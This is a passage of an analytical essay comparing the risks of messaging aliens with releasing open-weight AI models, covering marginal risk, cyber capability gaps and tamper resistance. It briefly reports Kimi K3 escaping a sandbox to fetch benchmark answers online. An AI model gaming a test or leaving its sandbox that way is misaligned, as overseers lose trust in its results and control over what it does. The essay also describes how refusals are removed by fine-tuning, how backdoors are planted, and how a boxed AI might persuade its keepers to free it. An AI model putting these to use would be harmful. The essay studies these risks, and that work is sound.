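Independence is harder to defend. Every recipient has the same model, so if it is useless for causing serious harm, they will all fail. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is useless in this way, and that otherwise each recipient has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to 43%. However, if there is a disaster, there is a greater chance of several than there would be under independence.

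Recipients also influence one another. Someone who finds a way to misuse the model can publish the method, which raises everyone else's chance of success. The first serious attack may lower that chance by putting governments and companies on guard. A developer also cannot determine the number of recipients from the download count, because automated systems may fetch the same file many times and one downloaded copy can serve a whole organization.

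The one in a million figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the true chance is one in a billion, a million independent recipients give a 0.1% chance of disaster. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that "very few people would do that" is not enough reassurance when almost anyone can get the model.

Much of the dispute about alien motives is also about whether civilizations' motives are independent of one another. If Sagan was right about survival, all old civilizations are peaceful for the same reason, so reaching more of them adds little danger. Lane, by contrast, argues that if a single civilization believes in the dark forest and acts on it, all the others live in a dark forest, whatever they believe.

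### Who is stronger, and who gains more?

METI's critics assume that a hostile recipient would be too powerful to resist. Billingham and Benford, setting out Hawking's concerns, mention a civilization that could harness the entire output of its star. This premise does not carry over to weights, because most people who misuse a model will be much weaker than the society around them. Police can arrest them, courts can punish them, and the prospect deters some from trying. The law is less effective against government hackers, criminals whose own country protects them, and anyone willing to die.

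The weights also reach the people who would have to stop an attack, whereas a METI message to hostile aliens doesn't make anyone on Earth better at resisting them. Supporters of open release often rely on this point, especially in cybersecurity, where wide access lets more researchers find software flaws before criminals do.

Zhang doubts that this will be enough. Defenders have to guard every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Unreliable AI tools also hurt defenders more, because a criminal can often retry a failed attack, but a hospital can't hand its most important systems to software that sometimes breaks them. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned toward expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The polling records opinions rather than actual attacks, and it dates from 2025, before the current models existed.

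Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant to estimate how long attackers spend on an operation. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median attacker had been inside the victim's network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and about 12% had been there for more than six months. These figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, but they show that many organizations take a long time to notice an attack. Defensive tools won't shorten that time unless organizations install them.

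Money may help the defenders. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they have a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text they read and write. Zhang treats this finding as a reason to take attackers' finances seriously, but it applies equally to defenders. Large banks and governments can outspend most criminal gangs, but schools and small clinics usually can't, even though they may hold data worth stealing.

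Defenders may also have better models than attackers. Hedlin reports the institute's July 2026 estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Defenders with access to the closed models could find and fix flaws before attackers had an open-weight model of similar strength. Attackers can try to use the closed models too, but only through hosted access, which the developer can monitor.

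This evidence suggests that attackers will gain more at first, mostly against organizations that are slow to install fixes. Defenders could gain more later, but nobody has shown that they will. In biology, where defenses take much longer to reach people, equal access would probably help defenders less.

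## What do recipients get, and what changes if they can modify it?

Anyone who decodes a METI message learns that a technological civilization exists and where it is, but may not learn much more. The 2017 transmission to Luyten's Star contained only music and a scientific tutorial for decoding it, which is why *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) calls the transmission symbolic. The Arecibo message included some chemistry, but a civilization with a telescope big enough to detect the message would have little need for that information.

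Recipients of model weights get a working capability. Someone who downloads a model that writes software can get working programs the same day, without learning to program or understanding how the model writes them.

This difference affects which recipients to fear. Knowing our location helps an enemy only if it can already act across several light years, and such a civilization has no use for our technology. Model weights provide some of the means to cause harm, so they matter most to people who have a motive but lack the skill. A government weapons laboratory gains less because it can hire experts. This is why the feared recipient is far stronger than the sender in the debate over messaging extraterrestrials but usually weak in the debate over releasing weights, a contrast that does not appear in either literature.

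### A language model for the aliens

One proposal would turn a METI message into an open-weight release. In the Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, suggest transmitting a curated language model. Aliens could learn one of our languages and question the model without waiting years for each answer.

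One of their examples is Meta's Llama-3-70B, which has about 70 billion weights and takes up around 130 gigabytes. They expect current technology to send about 100 bits per second over interstellar distances, so sending the whole model would take some 330 years, even to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. They propose shrinking it to a few gigabytes through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, and sending it in less than 20 years.

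Twenty years at 100 bits per second is not quite enough to send that model. It comes to 63 billion bits, less than one bit for each of Llama's weights, and the model probably wouldn't still perform well at that size. A smaller model would fit, and more powerful lasers would speed up transmission. Even a 5-gigabyte model would be about 24 million times as long as the Arecibo message.

A language model would disclose far more than a greeting or a picture, because recipients could ask it questions that nobody on Earth chose or foresaw. Hostile recipients could ask about human diseases, weapons or politics. They could also run thousands of copies and test lies on them until they found some that humans tend to believe. Careful curation would remove some of the sensitive facts, but the model would probably still show how people think in general, since that is the point of sending one. Marchis and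 López-Francos call the idea "potentially risky" and acknowledge that unfriendly aliens could misuse the information.

Aliens who received a model's weights could learn about humanity from them but would gain almost no capability, because anyone able to receive and run the file presumably has better computers than ours. Users on Earth gain a useful tool from the same file but learn little about humanity that they didn't already know.

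In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) advise against transmitting any code. They think a peaceful sender should avoid the types of message that a careful recipient would have reason to fear, and should instead send plain text, images or music in a simple format. A cautious civilization might delete a language model without running it.

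A less cautious recipient could do whatever it liked with the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers an AI envoy aboard a space probe and argues that nobody can prove in general that the envoy's actions toward a more capable alien AI would be safe. A transmitted model would be in a weaker position than that envoy, because its recipients could pause, copy and retrain it.

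### Taking the safeguards off

Recipients of model weights can edit them to change what the model can do and which requests it refuses, whereas editing a radio greeting gives its recipients no new power over us.

Hosted models usually have filters that check requests and answers. These are separate programs, so someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave them out. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but further training can remove them too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss-120b. Afterward the model refused almost none of the unsafe requests they tried and did about as well as before on difficult science questions.

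People can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning a model on harmless, widely used data can erode its safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical records might therefore make it less safe without noticing.

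Only one person has to retrain the model, because anyone can then download the altered version. Most criminals' lack of AI skills therefore offers less protection. The radicalized microbiology student in Zhang's example would only need to know where to find a model that somebody else had retrained.

A model's abilities can also grow after release, even if nobody changes its weights. Users can give it a web browser, let it try a task many times, or use software to split a long job among several copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that repeated reasoning and small amounts of fine-tuning have raised models' performance well above what was advertised. A test on release day measures what the model can do with the tools available then, so it may understate the eventual risk. If the developer repeats the test later and the results are worse, it can restrict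 access to a hosted model but not to weights it has already released.

Relying on tests also has a more general problem. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in hacking. The biology version was trained with a web browser, and the hacking version on challenges from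 security competitions.

The biology training partly worked. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the estimated expert score of 20%. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built extra training data to address that weakness. Compared with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, it scored one point higher on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. In separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

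The hacking version barely improved, with gains on professional-level challenges that were within the margin of error, and it still performed worse than o3. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from errors such as misjudging how long commands would take or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

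Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Somebody searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but somebody trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

Under OpenAI's policies, a model reaches the "High" risk level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified versions stayed below High in both fields. OpenAI then published the weights.

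The safeguards on gpt-oss failed, but releasing it still looked acceptable because the model wasn't capable enough to reach the High threshold even without them. That reason will stop applying as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

The test also wasn't a true worst case, because the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools and didn't try putting back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. It was still a much more serious test than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests. Few developers have followed the example, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported this kind of test before release.

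### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If recipients can remove refusals this easily, a developer might do better to release a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of warning words, or about 8% of the main training text. A less strict filter sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which restored roughly half of them.

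The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On questions about the missing biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick up clues by comparing the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

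However, the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did better in this case. It uses extra training to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but further training quickly undoes it, even training on ordinary encyclopedia text. The table shows how each safeguard fared.

| Safeguard | Retraining on the missing text | A passage with the answer in the prompt | Both attacks together |
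|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails much sooner | Resists | Fails |
| Both safeguards | Resists | Resists | Fails |

It is unclear how much the passage attack matters. If a search engine can find the passage, a person could read it without the model's help. But human experts search for answers in their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that nobody seems to have tested whether large models that never learned a subject also search it less effectively.

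The ten thousand steps of retraining also took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They are more hopeful that good data will be hard to get. Their attack used a research dataset that was fairly harmless by design, and making it and its tests cost over $200,000. Dangerous data should be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

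OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and used only about half as much text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but whose biology data was not reduced in this way, and found no clear loss of biological skill. The results may differ because halving the text from some collections is much milder than removing nearly all text on a subject.

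Filtering training data works best when the danger lies in precise facts that appear in only a few documents. It doesn't reliably prevent bad behavior that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abusive messages. Hacking is difficult to filter for because much of the technical knowledge it requires is also needed to be a good programmer.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro cuts

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit its new model's hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

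Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, which allows an unusually clean comparison. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

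The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so somebody who wants to break into computers still gains far more from the upgrade than the filtering took away.

Whether Moonshot met its aim depends on the test. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so by that measure K3.1 Pro gave attackers nothing new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated networks, which require long chains of actions. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new networks as a closed model Anthropic had released in June, a level no open-weight model had reached before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

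These scores describe the model as Moonshot published it. A recipient could train a copy on the missing material. Descriptions of software flaws are probably much easier to collect than material on weapons biology, because security researchers publish so many, so a skilled attacker might close the gap between 90.5% and 81%.

### What tamper resistance cannot yet do

With enough data and training, somebody can undo any safeguard in a model they possess, so tamper resistance can at best make the job too slow or too expensive for most people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that the job still takes very little time or money. Developers of new methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps. Even a safeguard that survives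 thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to remove. Methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

It is also hard to measure how much work an attacker must do to get past a model's defenses. An attacker can modify a model in many ways and needs only one to work, while most researchers test their defenses against just a few kinds of retraining. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure the work in steps, tokens, computing power or human effort. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense holds, because a slightly different version might have succeeded.

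O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on documents containing false biology, reasoning that wrong beliefs might be harder to undo than ignorance. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often made the filtered models better at answering the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

A METI sender can withhold information more easily than a model developer can. Recipients of the 1,679-digit Arecibo message can't extract any fact about Earth that isn't already in it. Language models can sometimes infer things that no single training document states, so a developer who removes every dangerous document may not have removed all the dangerous knowledge.

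A developer could instead withhold part of the model permanently, for example by keeping a few layers on its own server while users run the rest. It could then cut off users' access. But the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. Running an encrypted model is currently even less practical, because existing methods handle only tens of millions of weights and frontier models have far more. In either case, users couldn't run the whole model independently, so it wouldn't really be an open-weight release.

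### Recipients who make repairs

The same freedom lets well-meaning recipients improve a model and the defenses around it. Tse and colleagues list several ways. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and look for biases or security flaws. They can also attack the model with the tools a real attacker would use, which is a more realistic test than sending questions to a company's server. Some research on a model's internal workings requires direct access to the weights.

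Some of the best evidence on how to make open weights safer comes from research that depended on open weights. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used one of Meta's openly available Llama models to draw up their list of warning words, and they published their own models so that others could study the inside of a network that lacks certain knowledge.

Recipients can also use a model for defense. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A company that can't send its code to an outside server can run the model on its own machines. If it finds a fault in the model, it can retrain its copy without waiting for the developer.

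Nothing like this can happen with a METI message. Friendly aliens at Luyten's Star could work out that our greeting was unwise, but changing their copy would not affect what other listeners had received. Their advice would take more than 12 years to reach us. The METI debate therefore lacks a premise that makes open release more attractive, and METI's critics have had no reason to answer it.

However, Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for open weights reaches only the people who choose to install it. That may be good enough for faults that hurt the user, because a business whose model gives customers wrong answers wants the corrected version.

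Restoring a safeguard to a released model doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with an attack has no reason to install a model that refuses. The only useful repairs against that person are to the target, such as fixing the software flaw that the model would exploit. Although anyone can remove or restore a safeguard, removing one is more effective, because the people who would install a restored version were unlikely to misuse the model anyway.

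This suggests that the case for repair is strongest for accidents, bias and insecure software, and weakest for biology.

### When the message is the danger

Some people worry instead that an alien message could harm whoever decodes it. Hippke and Learned observe that a malicious message would take far fewer resources to send than a fleet of warships. A long message would probably need a computer to decompress or display it, and the computer would then be following alien instructions. They imagine a message that opens with a friendly greeting and attaches a "galactic library" in the form of an AI that would answer questions once somebody ran it.

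Suppose a government runs the AI anyway, in a sealed computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. Hippke and Learned doubt that this would be enough to contain it, because running the AI is pointless unless people talk to it. The AI might offer them a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing power, or promise a guard a cure for his dying daughter. They argue that if there is some chance of escape in every period, the AI will eventually get out.

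That step assumes that the experiment never ends and that the yearly chance of escape doesn't fall too quickly. With a constant 1% chance each year, the chance of escape within a century is about 63%, and it approaches certainty over time. But the keepers could end the experiment or learn from experience, and if the chance halves every year, the total stays below 2% forever. A more solid claim is that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe, so someone who will accept no risk has to destroy it. Hippke and Learned would still read it, because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.

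Alien programmers would have to write code for computers they had never seen, unless the recipients built a special machine to run it. AI developers don't face this obstacle, because they publish weights in formats that work on ordinary hardware, and people download a model to run it.

A downloaded model can contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only when a particular phrase or situation triggers it. For example, a coding model might write good programs until it sees a certain company's name, then start inserting security holes. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. Groups also tend to adapt and republish one another's open-weight models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that this makes it easier for a single person involved to plant something harmful.

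Checking the training data may not be enough either, because data that looks harmless on its own might help create a backdoor when mixed with other data. If so, a company could test a suspicious dataset for a backdoor, find nothing wrong, and still produce one by combining the dataset with its own good data.

A model can also surprise its users without anyone planning it. Constantin mentions that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to find a benchmark's answers online. The incident shows that recipients can't assume a model will stay where they put it, though it was nothing like an alien takeover. If thousands of applications rely on the same few models, a single flaw can make many of those applications fail at once.

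People who download weights are still much safer than people who run an alien program would be. They usually know who published the model, and they can compare it with others, share their findings with thousands of users and delete it if something looks wrong. Researchers are working on cryptographic records that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data, but these aren't practical yet. A checksum can confirm that a copy matches the published file, but not that the file is free of backdoors. Testing can't confirm that either, because a backdoor may respond to a phrase that no tester thinks to try.

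## Is there added risk if recipients could learn or obtain it anyway?

A message or a model adds no danger if it gives its recipients nothing they don't already have. Frank Drake relied on this idea when he told Martin Ryle that television and radar had already revealed Earth's presence. Unlike most claims about aliens, Drake's concerns quantities that people can at least roughly measure. Defenders of open-weight releases argue similarly when they point to search engines, textbooks and other companies' models.

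### How far our signals carry

A distant civilization can detect a radio signal only if it stands out from the noise in the civilization's own receiver. Haqq-Misra and colleagues express the greatest distance at which this is possible as

r ∝ √(PG / Bν)

P is the transmitter's power, and G is its gain, or how tightly the antenna concentrates that power in one direction. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal occupies, and ν is the signal's frequency. The formula uses ∝, "is proportional to", because the distance also depends on the receiver.

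Bandwidth makes the biggest difference in practice because it varies so much. A receiver picks up noise from every frequency the signal occupies, so a signal that concentrates its power in a fraction of a hertz is much easier to find than one that spreads the same power over millions of hertz. The table gives the detection ranges for an observer with one square kilometer of antenna.

| Transmission | Power (kilowatts) | Gain | Bandwidth (hertz) | Range (light years) |
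|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 800 | 100 million | 0.1 | 200,000 |
| Evpatoria radar, narrow band | 100 | 30 million | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 300 | 10 | 1 | 50 |
| Arecibo radar, broad band | 800 | 100 million | 20 million | 4.5 |
| Lone Signal message | 10 | 1 million | 60,000 | 1.5 |

These figures are rough. Scaling down from the narrow-band range, the formula gives about 14 light years for Arecibo's broadband signal, not 4.5. But the differences are so large that the errors hardly matter. The message from Lone Signal, the company that paid for the study, would fade out well before the nearest star, 4.2 light years away.

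The carrier wave, the steady tone underlying a television broadcast, has a tiny range compared with the best radar, but it reaches nearby stars in all directions. Stations send most of their power toward the horizon, and as Earth turns, each one sweeps across almost all the sky visible from its latitude twice a day. Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that any watchers are much more likely to have noticed this leakage than any METI message so far.

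Billingham and Benford also calculate that detecting leakage from 50 light years away takes about a square kilometer of antenna. But they doubt that anyone has pointed such an antenna at us, and they note that Parkes, a large Australian radio telescope, couldn't detect our television even from Alpha Centauri. Seth Shostak had claimed that aliens a few hundred light years away could find us with an antenna the size of Chicago. Billingham and Benford put its cost at $60 trillion, close to the world's annual output at the time, but they used an area of 24,800 square kilometers, roughly that of the whole metropolitan region. The city itself covers about 600 square kilometers, which would bring the cost down to around $1.4 trillion. A civilization much older than ours might be able to afford that.

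Some kinds of leakage are fading. Digital television puts less of its power into the carrier wave, and militaries have replaced the big Cold War radars with ones that hop between frequencies and are much harder to detect. But engineers have proposed using microwave beams to send power to and from spacecraft. Billingham and Benford estimate that these could reach an effective power of 10¹⁷ watts, about as much as a beacon designed to be noticed from 1,000 light years away.

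### A million to one, or half a million to one

Radar offers better support for Drake's reply than television does. In *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, Zaitsev (2008) counted about 1,400 sets of transmissions from radars that study planets and asteroids, but only 16 sets of METI transmissions. The radar transmissions covered 2,000 times as much of the sky and lasted 500 times as long in total. Zaitsev multiplied these two ratios and concluded that a hostile civilization was a million times more likely to detect the radar. By this reasoning, anyone worried about such a civilization should ban radar astronomy before banning METI. But we need radar to track dangerous asteroids, so Zaitsev considered the discussion of METI's dangers meaningless.

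Multiplying 2,000 by 500 to make radar a million times more detectable than messages counts the extra transmissions twice. A civilization that watches us constantly can detect us if a beam ever crosses it, so its chance of detecting us depends on how much of the sky the beams have covered, and radar has covered 2,000 times as much as messages have. A civilization that looks our way only at random moments has to catch a beam while it is on, so its chance depends on total transmission time. That makes radar about 500 times more detectable, if the beams are equally wide.

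Billingham and Benford reply that radars point at asteroids, while METI senders point at stars. They assume the Arecibo beam covers 1/100,000 of the sky. About 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars lie within 100 light years, so a beam pointed at random would have a 2% chance of hitting one. The radar uses its far-reaching narrow-band mode for only about an hour a year, or 1/10,000 of the time. Multiplying that fraction by 2% gives a chance of about one in 500,000 that the radar is hitting such a star in this mode at any given moment.

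They think even this estimate is too high, because the radar mostly points along the plane in which asteroids orbit and stays in narrow-band mode for only about a minute at a time. The estimate also counts all of those stars as targets, whether or not anyone lives there. They quote Zaitsev, who wrote in 2007 that the chance of the radar reaching inhabited zones was "insignificantly small".

But one in half a million is in effect the chance that the radar is hitting some nearby star at a random moment, and radar astronomers have been transmitting for decades. Zaitsev's figures allow a rough estimate of how many stars they have hit. If radar has covered about 0.2% of the sky, it has probably hit roughly four of those 2,000 stars. Nearly all of the 16 METI sets went to nearby stars that the senders had chosen. So for stars close enough to answer within a century or two, a handful of messages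 has done more to announce us than all of radar astronomy. Most of the radar signal that reached the four stars was also broadband, which is hard to detect beyond a few light years.

Zaitsev's conclusion is sounder for distant stars, because a beam continues past its target and radar has covered much more of the background sky than METI has. But his argument about banning radar first doesn't work. People can reasonably accept the risk from radar because it may save a city from an asteroid, yet refuse a smaller risk with less benefit.

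### Weak messages and powerful beacons

The calculations support METI's defenders on weak messages, though not quite for Drake's reason. The Lone Signal message adds almost nothing to the risk from television, mainly because nobody at any star could detect it.

For powerful transmissions, the numbers support the critics. A beacon with a range of 1,000 light years would signal each star on its list repeatedly. At that distance, a watcher would need about 400 square kilometers of antenna to detect our television, and would catch a radar beam only by luck. The beacon could therefore reveal us to civilizations that would otherwise never notice us.

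Some of METI's defenders argue that aliens could detect life here without radio, because Earth's atmosphere has contained a lot of oxygen for about 2.4 billion years. That might be true, but aliens would need other evidence, such as city lights seen through a good enough telescope, to tell that anyone here can build a transmitter.

This reply is also in tension with the reason for sending messages. The more certain it is that aliens already know about us, the less a message can do to end our isolation, except by telling them we would like to talk. Anyone who claims both that a message changes nothing and that it might change history needs to explain what the invitation adds and why its effects would only be good.

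### Marginal risk

In the AI debate, the corresponding argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues did much to establish this test for open models in a 2024 paper. Suppose a model gives correct instructions for making a poison. Releasing it changes little if a web search turns up the same instructions in a minute, but a lot if finding them would otherwise take a trained chemist a month. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these cases, because they differ only in how easily people could find the instructions without it.

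In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues tell developers to make this comparison with both existing tools and closed models, and to match their precautions to the result. A release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them needs standardized tests and shared safety guidance. For one well below the frontier, simplified tests and industry self-governance are enough.

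Tse and colleagues also want developers to assess what a well-funded group could get out of the model after modifying it, because safeguards are easy to remove. They concede that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. A developer that reports only whether its model passed or failed a dangerous task hasn't measured marginal risk.

### How far behind are the open models?

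The estimate that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI matched open models with closed ones that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives the four-month figure.

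The seven-month estimate comes from tests on simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of this kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

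The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025, but it doesn't seem to have narrowed much since. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI produced with its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Even after Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with a closed model from June, AISI judged that the gap had broadly held.

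The lag between proprietary and open models is somewhat shorter on measures that aren't limited to hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match proprietary models' scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

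A gap in months doesn't measure how much weaker open models are, because progress is uneven. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A model four months behind in May therefore lacked much more of that ability than one four months behind in March. The models anyone can download can also become much more dangerous while the gap in months stays the same.

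### Using a model and having it

How far an open model lags behind the best closed models is a good measure of its added risk only if people who might cause harm could realistically use the closed models instead. Someone who uses a hosted model to attack a company has to get past the developer's filters and monitoring, but someone who has the weights doesn't. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

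A criminal's realistic alternatives are therefore the best open model already available, plus whatever help a hosted model will give despite its safeguards. On AISI's new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was several months behind the best closed models but ahead of every earlier open model. A developer that set its precautions only by how far its model trailed closed ones could treat such a release as unremarkable, even though the release gave many people an ability they had never had without supervision.

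Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by advising that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. But they also point out that hosted access is an imperfect barrier, because customers can sometimes remove a model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service, and people have misused ordinary chatbots too. The weaker the controls on closed models, the less risk an equally capable open model adds. A developer that makes this argument should show that the controls are weak.

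A release can also add risk by making an existing ability cheaper to use, even if it introduces no new one. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. V4-Pro was considerably less capable on those networks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

METI's defenders overlook a similar difference when they treat leakage as equivalent to a message. A civilization that detects a television carrier wave learns that somebody has built a transmitter. It may not be able to watch the program, because the picture signal occupies a wider band and becomes undetectable at a much shorter distance, and it learns nothing about whether we want a reply. In both debates, what is already available provides less than the release or message would. This comparison is an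 inference from the two debates, and the difference is easier to measure for AI, where researchers can give people either kind of access and compare what they accomplish.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

Another way to judge marginal risk is to see whether harm increases after a release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, revisits his argument that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become public in April 2026. He thought hacking incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a "step change in risk". His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached a level similar to Mythos's, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed.

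A wave of critical software flaws was then disclosed, in what some people called Black October. One was in GitLab, which many programmers use to store their code. Lambert still largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

The argument also depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos. If Barry's gap of six to seven months is measured back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August, the model was on par with the frontier models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Its release would then be a poor test of what Mythos could have done.

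Black October is hard to interpret too. Defenders disclose flaws in order to fix them, so a wave of disclosures could mean that the defense is working. A count of disclosures also doesn't show how many flaws people found with open models, with closed models, or without AI. The episode is therefore evidence about AI and hacking in general, but only weak evidence about what open release added.

Epoch AI has more direct evidence. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Firefox's programmers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with the weights could do this repeatedly without the model's developer watching. Lambert replies, reasonably, that an exploit is only one step, because the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website. But attackers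 had to do that before the model existed too, and the model has made the difficult step, writing the exploit, cheaper.

### A bigger danger elsewhere

Some people who worry about AI think open weights are a distraction. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the greatest current danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build increasingly powerful successors until nobody can contain them. Current open models aren't capable enough to start this process, and smaller companies don't have the computing power for it. The leading companies do have the computing power, and their unreleased models are far ahead, by a margin that is probably growing. On this view, the urgent task is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights.

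The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and discloses this at the start. That interest is relevant, but the argument is plausible regardless. If the main fear is uncontrolled self-improvement, it probably won't begin with a model that is months behind and runs on rented chips.

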